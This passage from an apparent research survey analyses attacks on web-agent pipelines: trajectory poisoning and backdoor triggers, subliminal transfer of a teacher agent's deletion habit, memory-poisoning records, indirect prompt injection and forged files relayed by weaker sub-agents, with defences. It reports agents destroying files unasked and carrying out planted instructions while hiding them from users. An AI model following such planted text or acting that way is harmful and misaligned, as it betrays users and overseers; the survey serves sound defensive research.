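Some conditions made the attack weaker. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger written as ordinary accessibility text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking string of the same length worked 8.4% of the time. On τ-Bench, a 3-billion-parameter model learned the backdoor about half as reliably as a 7-billion-parameter one, though models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were just as vulnerable as the 7-billion one. An attack that sent the agent to another website succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent then completed only 5% of its tasks, which a developer would notice if the trigger came up in testing.

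### Traits that pass through filtered data

A student can also pick up a teacher's habit from records in which the habit never appears. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. For example, they told a model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on the numbers alone. The second model sometimes started to name cats as its favourite animal.

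In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) looked for the same effect in agents that manage files and accounts. They trained a teacher to delete things, then had it produce 400 short plans for tasks that didn't call for deletion. They discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or used a word such as "remove" or "purge", and trained a student on the rest. They then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could delete something or choose a milder action.

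The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training. A control student, whose teacher had learned from the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletion, did so in 6.9%. The teachers' plans were short and went straight to one action, and copying that style accounts for some of the increase. In a second environment, where the agent could investigate first and its actions took effect, the student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of runs, compared with 11.2% for the control and 6.4% for the untrained model.

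The size of the effect is very uncertain, because three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. A language model that checked the filtered plans found one bad plan in 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the effect. The filter may account for some of the effect, because it discarded 39% to 84% of the biased teacher's plans, which changed the tasks the student saw. But the effect also appeared with larger models, where the filter kept most of the data.

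Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the original effect with number sequences depends heavily on the training method. LoRA is a cheap way to adapt a model by training a small addition to each weight matrix instead of the matrix itself:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

The original matrix W₀ stays fixed, B and A are two much smaller matrices, α controls the strength of the change, and the rank r limits its complexity. The traits transferred most strongly at middling ranks, more weakly when r was very low or very high, and not at all when the researchers trained all the weights.

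The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model, trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. Without that prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1, while Dang and colleagues found most of theirs in that model. Agents' plans contain much more information than number sequences, so they may transmit a habit in more ways. Dang and colleagues used only LoRA, so their results don't show whether the effect would also occur with full fine-tuning.

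For web agents, hidden transfer is probably a smaller danger than poisoned records. Cloud and colleagues saw it mainly when teacher and student shared a base model, whereas AgentSymbiotic trains a Llama model on trajectories from Claude. Dang and colleagues found a weaker effect from Llama to Qwen (25.5%, against 16.2% before training), but one of the three runs fell well below the untrained model. They also trained a teacher to delete things only when a trigger phrase appeared. Its students did not inherit the habit, although the teacher had learned it less firmly. When the task clearly forbade deletion, the students almost always complied.

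### Bad records in the large model's examples

Poisoning the small model's weights took hundreds of bad examples, but a single bad record in a store of past trajectories can do harm if the large model retrieves it.

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on agents that reuse stored trajectories, using WebArena and VisualWebArena, a version of the benchmark with more images. The attacker can write on one website, for example in a product description, but has no access to the agent or its memory. The agent reads that text during a first task and stores the trajectory. During a later task on a different website, it receives the stored trajectory as a relevant example. The attack succeeds if the agent then does what the attacker wanted, such as adding a product to the cart or posting a fake review.

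The researchers used about 280 pairs of tasks and three kinds of planted text: a plain instruction, a message posing as an urgent system notice, and an instruction that applied only if the agent was having trouble. They tested the third kind with and without simulated faults, such as clicks that did nothing.

| Model | Plain instruction | False system notice | "If in trouble", no faults | "If in trouble", with faults |
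|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 32.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 22.3% | 6.4% | 23.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5% | 14.5% | 6.0% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.3% | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

GPT-5.2 was much easier to fool with a false system notice than the cheaper GPT-5-mini, so using a stronger model to read the store doesn't guarantee protection. The first task gave almost no warning, because the planted text took effect during fewer than 1% of first tasks in the four models Zou and colleagues checked.

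Zou and colleagues conclude that agents under stress are easier to manipulate, but other explanations also fit the jump from 3.6% to 32.5%. The planted text was an instruction to act only if the agent was having trouble, so an agent that followed it exactly would not act on it until the faults began. The runs with faults were also more than twice as long, which gave the attack more chances to succeed. Testing the plain instruction with the same faults would help separate these effects.

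The percentages assume that the agent has already stored and retrieved the bad record, because the researchers put it in the prompt themselves. They paired tasks by similarity of meaning, as a real memory system would, but an attacker can't be sure that the agent will retrieve any given record, so the rate per task would be lower in practice. But the agent can retrieve the same record for many tasks.

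It can also make copies. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe an agent's memory with two operations:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before task t, the retrieval step ρ uses the user's request xₜ to select content cₜ from the memory Mₜ₋₁. After the task, the update step U adds the new trajectory τₜ to the memory. If the agent retrieves a harmful instruction and follows it, the new trajectory contains the harmful action too. A later task can retrieve that trajectory instead of the original record, so deleting the original no longer solves the problem.

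Yang and colleagues planted one hostile text in each of 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and tracked it through five memory systems. All five were vulnerable, though to very different degrees. Adapting the text to the particular memory system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. The agents used software tools instead of web pages, but a web agent would update and retrieve its memory in the same way.

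Many memory systems keep only selected or rewritten content, but this doesn't reliably stop an attack. *MemPoison* (2026) reports success rates of up to 95% for text designed to be kept by systems that extract only part of what an agent sees. Removing duplicates does help against cruder attacks, such as an earlier one described in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents were easier to exploit if they wrote to memory and read from it more readily, and that existing defences against prompt injection did not cover these attacks. *MemVenom* (2026) extends the attack to both the text and the screenshots that some web agents store.

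AgentSymbiotic depends on heavy use of its store. A developer could reduce the risk by retrieving examples less often, but the large model would then lose some of whatever benefit it gets from them.

### Following a bad record around the cycle

No one appears to have published an attack on a complete cycle of this kind. The studies above test its parts separately, with different models and tasks, so any account of how the parts combine is partly guesswork.

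If the large model follows the seller's note once, the trajectory goes into the store and the training data. One example among thousands probably won't change the small model. But the large model may retrieve the record for later address changes and repeat the harmful step, and each repetition adds another bad example to the next round of training.

A rough calculation shows how far this would have to go. Let q be the share of new tasks for which the large model retrieves a bad record, s the share of those in which it follows the record, and n the number of steps in a trajectory. If every affected trajectory contains one harmful step, the harmful share of the new training data is

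f = q × s / n

If s is 20%, near the upper end of the results from Zou and colleagues, and n is seven steps, the large model has to retrieve a bad record in 17.5% of its tasks for f to reach 0.5%, the smallest share that had a measurable effect on WebArena. For f to reach 1%, where the attack almost always worked, the model has to retrieve a bad record in 35% of its tasks. An agent with varied tasks is unlikely to retrieve one seller's note that often, but an agent that handles the same shop's orders all day might.

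The small model might also learn a harmful behavior that, unlike a backdoor, needs no trigger. In the tests by Boisvert and colleagues, every harmful action came with the same trigger text. When the large model copies a harmful step from an old example, the current page may contain no such text, so the small model would learn to take that step on ordinary pages. Routine testing would be more likely to reveal this behavior than a backdoor, but until then it would affect more users.

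A small model that has already been tampered with can also add harmful trajectories to the store as it explores. Speculative data synthesis offers some protection while the two models build training data together, because the program discards any action that wouldn't be among the large model's candidates. But the small model explores without that check, and selecting trajectories by task success would miss a harmful step in a successful task.

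Cleaning up would mean deleting the original record and every later trajectory that copied it, then retraining the small model without them. To find them, the developer needs to know each trajectory's provenance, including which model produced it, which pages that model read and which stored examples were in its prompt. Provenance would not reveal a habit passed on through data that looked clean. To detect such a habit, Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks. In a shop, the test could ask the agent to deal with a duplicate order and check whether it cancels one without asking.

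## How easily small and large models are misled by web content

Very small models follow hostile text on web pages more often than other models do, but among the larger models that developers usually pair, training seems to matter more than size. In the tests of stored records described earlier, GPT-5.2 followed a false system notice far more often than the cheaper GPT-5-mini. A page filter or sub-agent running on a small model is therefore not always the weak point of its pipeline.

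### Hostile text already on the web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for injections that people have published. They searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 telltale phrases, and added matches from two search engines for internet-connected servers. They reviewed all 31,206 matches to remove harmless ones, such as tutorials about prompt injection, and kept 15,387.

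Most of these texts have aims other than theft. About 4,000 object to AI systems using the site's content, 3,000 try to expose bots, and 1,500 promote something, such as a page or a job candidate. In Common Crawl, site operators had placed 81% of the texts. Another 18% were in material such as job adverts and marketplace listings, which is where a hostile seller's note would appear. The search could find only known phrases, so the real number is higher.

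The researchers took 100 different planted texts, each with the page it came from, and had 13 models summarise each page in four formats. They read all 5,200 results and counted an attack as successful if the model followed the planted text instead of summarising the page.

| Models | Followed the text | Flagged the text | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
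| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed (size unknown) | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

The small models followed the planted text more than three times as often as the large ones and rarely flagged it, so a model relying on their summaries would seldom get a warning. In six cases, a model flagged the text but still followed it.

The small group has only three models, with 0.8, 2.6 and 8 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 9 billion counts as medium, and the medium group did as well as the closed models, which include GPT-5.4. The result therefore points to a risk with models small enough to run on a laptop or phone. It doesn't show that GPT-5 mini or a 30-billion-parameter model would be easy to mislead. The test also covered only summaries, so it is more relevant to a sub-agent that reads pages than to one that clicks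 buttons.

### Model family and training

Text written for any bot that visits a page is much weaker than attacks by people who can see the agent's responses and try again. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. The attacker controlled part of one item the agent would read, such as an email or web page, and could see the conversation up to that point. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

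Within the Claude family, the larger models were harder to mislead. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on the small Haiku 4.5. But Haiku was much harder to mislead than Gemini 2.5 Pro, another maker's large flagship model, which had the highest rate in the competition at 8.5%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, the light version of its generation, also resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier.

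Capability was a poor predictor of attack success across the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on a set of difficult science questions, which could easily be chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. The researchers attribute most of the differences between models to model family and training.

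The comparison within the Claude family is imperfect because Haiku could reason before acting and the other two models could not. In a separate test of Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with reasoning and 35% without it. If reasoning helps Haiku in the same way, the competition's results understate how much easier Haiku is to mislead than Opus.

### Attacks that work on more than one model

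The risk to a mixed pipeline also depends on whether the same text misleads both models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the easiest targets, never succeeded on Opus and succeeded only 1% of the time on Sonnet. Qwen3 VL 235B is itself a large model, so size alone does not explain why attacks transferred from robust models to vulnerable ones but rarely the other way.

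This limits how much protection a second model adds. Let p_L be the share of attempts that mislead the large model, and t the share of those that also mislead the small one. If an attack has to mislead both models, its success rate is

p_both = t × p_L

For Opus 4.5, p_L is 0.5% and t is between 44% and 81%, so p_both is between 0.2% and 0.4%. If Haiku and Opus made unrelated mistakes, it would be 1.3% × 0.5%, or less than 0.01%. Haiku would therefore stop somewhere between a fifth and just over half of the attacks that work on Opus. (A page filter can also drop hostile text simply because it has nothing to do with the task, which this calculation leaves out.)

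The transfer rates may be too high because competitors could reuse an attack that had worked on one model against the next, so the attacks that beat Opus may already have worked on many other models. But a real attacker who didn't know which models a pipeline used would probably also start with attacks that work on many models.

### When the larger model is the easier target

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as command-line agents on 40 tasks, such as fixing software and organising files. The attacker's text was in something the agent might read during the task, such as a file or a program's output. A language model judged whether the text had influenced the agent's actions or decisions, and an automatic check looked for concrete traces of harm, such as a stolen file.

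According to the judge, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and only 8.4% on the much cheaper GPT-5-Nano. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary part of the job and carried them out alongside the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so a user would have had little reason to suspect anything. GPT-5.4 was about as capable as GPT-5 on the same tasks without attacks, but attacks on it succeeded 12.6% of the time, so it is possible to make a capable model less likely to follow planted instructions.

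Size had no consistent effect among the models with published parameter counts. Attacks succeeded less often on the larger of two Llama models (22.0% versus 29.9%) and the larger of two Gemma models (13.8% versus 18.7%). Among the Qwen models, attacks succeeded more often as size increased, from 10.4% at 4 billion parameters to 20.9% at 14 billion and 25.7% at 32 billion. The smallest Qwen model was also from a newer generation, which may explain its low rate.

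*Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) avoided that complication by testing five model sizes from the same generation, Qwen-2.5, on 480 artificial prompts in which hostile text replaced harmless data.

| Model | Correct on clean prompts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% |
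| Qwen-2.5-14B (compressed) | 100% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% |

The rate rises with size up to 7 billion parameters and then falls slightly, although the fall could be due to chance. The 20-point gap between Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are almost the same size, is larger than any gap among the Qwen models. The tests used short prompts rather than web pages, but the results are no reason to expect smaller models to be easier to mislead than larger ones from the same family.

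### Failure that looks like resistance

The smallest Qwen model has the lowest attack success rate of the five, but it also gets a quarter of the clean prompts wrong. To succeed, an attack on an agent has to mislead the model, and the model then has to carry out the harmful action. A weak model can appear safe because it fails to carry out the action, which may explain some of the failed attacks on the smallest Qwen model.

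The two scores in INFUSE help to separate these parts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the judge found that the hostile text had influenced 29.9% of runs, but the automatic check found traces of harm in only 16.2%. For GPT-5, the two figures were 26.3% and 25.8%. Llama was therefore slightly easier to mislead, while GPT-5 was much more likely to finish what the attacker wanted. (The scores don't always fit this pattern, since the check found more compromised runs of GPT-5.4 than the judge did.)

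GPT-5-Nano's low attack success rate is probably not explained entirely by its weaker ability to complete tasks. Without attacks, it completed 65.0% of the tasks, compared with 92.5% for GPT-5. Dividing each model's attack success rate by its completion rate gives about 13% for GPT-5-Nano and 28% for GPT-5. This adjustment is crude because a harmful action can be much easier than the user's task. Llama-3.2-3B completed only 17.5% of the tasks without attacks.

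Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate in INFUSE, 3.2%, because its runs often stopped when they reached a cost limit. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn against interpreting the result as robustness.

Page format can also make models look less vulnerable than they are. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed the planted text 3.9% of the time when they read the page as plain text, 1.1% with HTML and 0.2% with the complete server response. But 20.3% of the HTML runs and 25.8% of the full-response runs ended in an error, compared with 0.7% of the plain-text runs, because the page was too long for some models in those two formats.

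Leaving out failed runs gives a fairer comparison:

adjusted rate = attacks followed / (runs − errors)

This raises the small models' overall rate from 4.2% to 5.0% and the large models' rate from 1.2% to 1.3%, so errors had made the gap between them look smaller than it was. On plain text, where errors were rare, the small models followed 8.0% of the attacks, while the other groups followed between 2.4% and 3.4%.

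Khodayari and colleagues suggest that HTML helps because it shows the model that a passage was hidden from human readers. A structured snapshot of the page, similar to an accessibility tree, also reduced the rate to 1.1%, with few errors. But the snapshot may leave out some hidden text, which would protect the model without the model having to recognise it. Either way, a developer who reduces pages to plain text to save tokens may make the small model easier to mislead.

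### How hard the attacker tries

Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 1.3% of the time in the public competition, 8.4% in INFUSE and 12.0% in a browser test by its maker. The attackers and tasks differed, so a small model's score from one study can't be meaningfully compared with a large model's score from another.

Better attackers can mislead the same model far more often. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it against GPT-5.1 on a copy of the competition's scenarios. It found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human attackers.

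Attacks are also more likely to succeed when the attacker can try many times. The technology news site VentureBeat, citing the system card (the safety document Anthropic publishes with a model), reported that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance of at least one success within 200 tries was 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 tries failed. A cheap model that reads thousands of pages gives an attacker far more chances than a large model that reads a few, even if attacks on both are equally likely to succeed on any one page.

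### Small and large models from one maker

The best evidence for a given pair of small and large models comes from tests in which their maker runs both against the same attacks. Anthropic tested the Claude 4.5 models this way in a browser, using an attacker that adapted over 100 tries per scenario. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time on Haiku, 13.8% on Sonnet and 8.0% on Opus. With improved safeguards around the models, the rates were 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.4%. Haiku with the improved safeguards was therefore much harder to mislead than Opus without safeguards.

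OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the family's three sizes, with Sol as the flagship, Terra as a lower-cost option and Luna as the fastest and most cost-efficient. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports results that OpenAI added to the card in August. Indirect prompt injections succeeded 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna, so the cheapest model resisted them best, by a small margin.

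Anthropic's tests ranked the same models in the opposite order, with the smaller GPT-5.6 models less robust than Sol. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the results from the system card for Claude Opus 5. On a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public competition, attackers succeeded against Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 tries. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, so one possible explanation is that the smaller models learned to resist that attacker's style but not others. The security company NeuralTrust reports that all three models had nearly perfect scores on a third test, which used known attacks, so that test can't be used to rank them.

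On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 tries 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. Safeguards again made a larger difference than the choice of model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that safeguards reduced the hijacking rate for Claude Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A developer who builds a pipeline from the models alone may not get the same protection.

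### Judging a given pair

Haiku 4.5 is easier to mislead than Opus 4.5 in both the competition and the browser test, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the order depends on the attacker, so neither can be assumed safer. If Haiku 4.5 were paired with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the large model would be easier to mislead. When the small model is a local one with a few billion parameters, it is sensible to assume that it is easier to mislead than the large model unless a test shows otherwise. These figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and training changes enough between generations that old rankings may not hold.

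A designer can learn more by testing both models in their actual roles, with the same hostile texts and the page format each will receive. The test should also include clean pages and count failed runs separately from runs in which the model ignored the attack and finished the user's task. If the small model only reads and reports, the designer should count every report that the hostile text changed, even if the small model took no harmful action, because the large model may act on that report.

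Such a test has to be large if both models are fairly robust. A designer needs about 2,200 independent attempts on each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between attack success rates of 1.3% and 0.5%. With 100 attempts on each, the designer would expect about one success against the less robust model and might well see none against either.

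## When a misled sub-agent reports to a strong orchestrator

A large model's resistance to hostile text offers little protection against a page it never reads. Suppose the order whose address is being changed has already shipped, and the orchestrator asks a small model to search the shop's help pages for a way to redirect the parcel. A stranger has posted a fake correction there with a different web address for the courier, and the small model reports that address as current. The orchestrator might have rejected the post if it had read it, but it sees only the small model's report.

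Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested this arrangement with stored files instead of web pages. Strong orchestrators almost never accepted certain forged records when they read the files themselves, but they often accepted the same claims when a weaker model read the files for them.

### A forgery that a careful reader can catch

The test used 180 short fictional facts, each paired with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two people designed the Velra compact. Because the facts are invented, a model can't know them from training and has to rely on the files. In the basic set-up, the researchers placed one forged file among 12 genuine ones. They left the record with the correct answer in place, so a careful reader could still find it.

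The forgeries had two flaws. Their dates were earlier than that of the record they claimed to correct, and they lacked the accession line, an archive reference that every genuine record carried. Wang and Mannby wrote several kinds:

- a correction notice, which claims that someone has amended the earlier record
- an archivist's note, in which a senior archivist claims that others have misread the record
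- repeated claims, in which several later sources give the false answer
- a "stacked" forgery, which combines these methods in five documents within a store of 35 files

They also wrote a correction notice without the two flaws, and a file containing an explicit instruction to the model, as in an ordinary prompt injection. They counted an error only if the model answered correctly when the forgery was absent and gave the forger's answer when it was present.

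The researchers ran the test in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and in a program of about 200 lines that let them control every prompt. Claude Code used Claude Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent. Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in the same respective roles.

### What changed when another model did the reading

The table gives the number of errors in 180 runs. In the last column, the sub-agent is a model of the same tier as the orchestrator.

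| Program | Forgery | Orchestrator reads | Small model alone | Small model reads for orchestrator | Equal model reads for orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Stacked | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code | Correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code | Correction notice without flaws | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex | Archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
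| Codex | Stacked | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex | Correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex | Repeated claims | 0 | – | 0 | – |

With the stacked forgery, Opus 5 made one error when it read the files itself, 75 when Haiku read them, and none when a model of its own tier read them. Delegation caused no errors in either product when the store contained no forgery, so delegation alone did not cause the problem. The sub-agent also had to be easier to deceive than the orchestrator.

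Wang and Mannby count only two errors in 1,080 runs in which the orchestrator did its own reading. That total excludes the forgeries that often fooled the orchestrator too. GPT-5.6 Sol believed the correction notice in 172 of 180 runs, and Opus believed the version without flaws in 175. Delegation can do little extra harm when the orchestrator would probably have been fooled anyway. It is dangerous when the small model misses a forgery that the large one would catch, and nobody has measured how common such forgeries are on the web.

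The title of the paper overstates the result somewhat. With the archivist's note, the pair in Claude Code made about as many errors as Haiku alone, but 15 of the pair's 20 errors were on facts that Haiku had answered correctly by itself. Chance accounts for some of this difference, because repeated runs on the same fact gave different results 13% of the time. With the stacked forgery, the pair made 75 errors, compared with 136 for Haiku alone, so Opus must have rejected many of the false claims.

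"Weak" here means easily fooled by these forgeries. In the researchers' own program, the repeated claims led Claude Opus 4.6 to make 4 errors in 180 runs when another Opus 4.6 read for it, 98 with GPT-4o mini, 118 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 148 with gpt-oss-20b. The last model is much newer and generally more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, so capability is again a poor predictor of resistance to the forgeries.

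The products would probably do better in ordinary use, where an orchestrator might open a file to check a surprising claim. Wang and Mannby forced the orchestrators to delegate by removing Opus's file tools and instructing Sol not to read the files. The orchestrator also usually asked sub-agents to summarise the files, whereas an orchestrator working alone had to choose between two names. This slight difference can't explain most of the gap, because sub-agents as capable as the orchestrator received the same kind of request and caused almost no errors.

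The effect also appeared with the stacked forgery in an issue tracker, a laboratory notebook and a policy archive. Delegation led to 8, 10 and 14 errors respectively in 20 runs each, while direct reading led to none. The effect did not appear in a code repository, where one text search is enough to check a claim. The models resisted the explicit instruction wherever the researchers tried it. The successful forgeries looked like records and contained no instructions, so they are harder to remove with a defence that searches for instructions.

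### What a summary leaves out

Sub-agents often leave out the details that would make a reader suspicious. When Opus read the stacked forgery itself, it noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96.

Opus accepted the false claim in 21 of those 96 runs (22%) and in 54 of the other 84 (64%). If every report had kept the warning and the 22% rate had applied to all 180 runs, Opus would have made about 39 errors instead of 75. This estimate is rough, because Haiku may have left out the warning when the forgery had convinced it most. With the archivist's note, the error rate was 7% when the report mentioned provenance and 13% when it didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

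Even with the warning, Opus made far more errors than when it read the file. A sentence about a missing reference number is easier to discount than two documents whose dates contradict each other. On a website, the equivalent details might be a post's author, its date, or its appearance in the comments rather than in the shop's own instructions, all of which are missing from a summary such as "the courier's new address is..."

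Shortening a message can weaken instructions as well as evidence. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) describes how fixed restrictions can change as agents pass them along, with summaries that drop a required field or turn a firm prohibition into a caveat. For example, "Do not redirect the parcel until the courier confirms" could become "the courier may need to confirm".

Repeated summarising makes such losses worse. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models in chains, where each agent had to work out rules and pass them on. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and disappeared when agents wrote each summary from the original record. The test measured only lost knowledge, but a web agent that keeps condensing its notes from page to page probably also loses track of where its information came from.

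Wang and Mannby suggest another cause: delegation may remove the chance to check a claim. Opus averaged 6.3 turns with its tools when it read the stacked store and 3.2 when it delegated. These counts are weak evidence, since Opus had no file tools in the delegated runs and could hardly have taken as many turns. The code repository result fits the explanation better, because claims there were unusually easy to check.

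Models also accepted a false report more often when it was presented as a sub-agent's result than as a message from another agent of equal standing. The researchers used the same report, word for word, in both cases. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 runs (85%) as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a peer's message. Orchestrators seem to treat the results of work they delegated as evidence.

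### When the report is the only evidence

Wang and Mannby ran a simulated test in which an attacking agent argued with a worker model, and the worker then wrote a report. An aggregator had to answer the question from that report without seeing the argument or the original record. The researchers used five models as the aggregator, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The attacker convinced the worker in 757 of 780 runs, and the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of them. The aggregators made no errors when the workers were honest, or when they received the original record alongside the false report.

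These figures reflect missing evidence more than poor judgment. The facts were fictional, and the only information about them was wrong, so a careful person would probably have repeated the error too. A real orchestrator might know something about the subject or be able to look it up. But if the system is designed to give it only sub-agent reports, replacing it with a better model won't help much.

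Another simulated test seems to contradict the results from the products. In Claude Code, Opus 5 had rejected nearly all of the stacked forgeries and archivist's notes. But when the researchers presented forged documents directly in the simulated test, it switched to the false answer 91% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so 100% of the time. Haiku 4.5 switched only 26% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 5%.

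Wang and Mannby don't explain the difference directly, but the set-ups suggest a reason. The simulated environment was only described in the prompt. The model first answered from the original text, and the researchers then changed the evidence. The model couldn't search files or look up the rest of the archive, so it was fairly reasonable for it to change its answer when it saw a new document. In the products, Opus could open the genuine record and compare the dates. When the correction notice had no flaws to find, Opus believed it in the product too. Strong models are therefore better at finding a flaw when they have the means to look for one, rather than more distrustful of documents in general.

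The same models were hard to persuade by assertion alone. When a peer agent insisted on a wrong answer, Opus 5 and Sol changed their answers 0% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku and 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Across 18 models, those that accepted more forged documents tended to accept fewer bare assertions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Preferring evidence to insistence is sensible, but it becomes a weakness when the orchestrator treats a misled sub-agent's report as evidence.

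### Checking the source

Wang and Mannby tried three remedies in one of the real programs, running each 40 times. Without a remedy, the delegating orchestrator made 15 errors.

| Remedy | Errors in 40 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| Sub-agent must quote the original record | 3 |
| Orchestrator receives a warning that the store may be unreliable | 1 |
| Orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 |

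All three helped, but there were too few runs to rank them. A general warning is the easiest to add, but it may hurt performance on ordinary tasks. Shops do change their policies and couriers do change their addresses, so an orchestrator that distrusts everything may reject genuine corrections. The warning also gives the model a hint that something may be wrong, which an attacker would not do.

Requiring a quotation works only if the quotation comes from the right document. The Delegent system described earlier checks whether a sub-agent's quotations appear in the documents it cites, so a quotation from a forged notice would pass. Wang and Mannby required a quotation from the original record, so the sub-agent had to find the document that the forgery claimed to correct.

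A second model that reviews the answer is a less reliable safeguard unless it examines good evidence. In *TeamBench* (2026), which tests teams of agents with separate roles, verifiers approved 49.4% of the work that an automatic grader rejected, but wrongly rejected good work much less often. In a simulated test by Wang and Mannby, a verifier that quoted the source prevented every error for each of three models, while one that only asserted the right answer protected two of them.

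An orchestrator that reads pages itself loses some of the savings from delegation, but not necessarily most of them. Suppose a sub-agent has to search 13 help pages of 10,000 tokens each. At the prices used earlier, GPT-5 mini reads them for about 3 cents, while Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $1.04. Having Fable then read only the two pages that support a claim adds 16 cents, which leaves about 84% of the saving. But a misled sub-agent may point only to the forged page, so for an important claim the orchestrator should itself look for the official page.

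The orchestrator can check where a claim came from later in a task only if the program has kept track of sources. *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) proposes storing a link from each retained claim to its evidence. If a later step fails, the program can retrieve that evidence, even for work the agent had considered finished. It also searches for relevant records that have lost their links. The links are meant to help agents recover from mistakes in long tasks, but they would also let an orchestrator see that a courier's address came from a stranger's post.

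### Relayed requests and poisoned web pages

A misled sub-agent can pass on an attacker's request as well as a false fact. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three frameworks in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse, read files and run programs. The attacker controlled a web page or file containing a request disguised as an error message. A sub-agent reported the "error", and the orchestrator treated the request as a step needed to finish the user's task. The researchers call this laundering because the request reaches the orchestrator as the output of a trusted agent.

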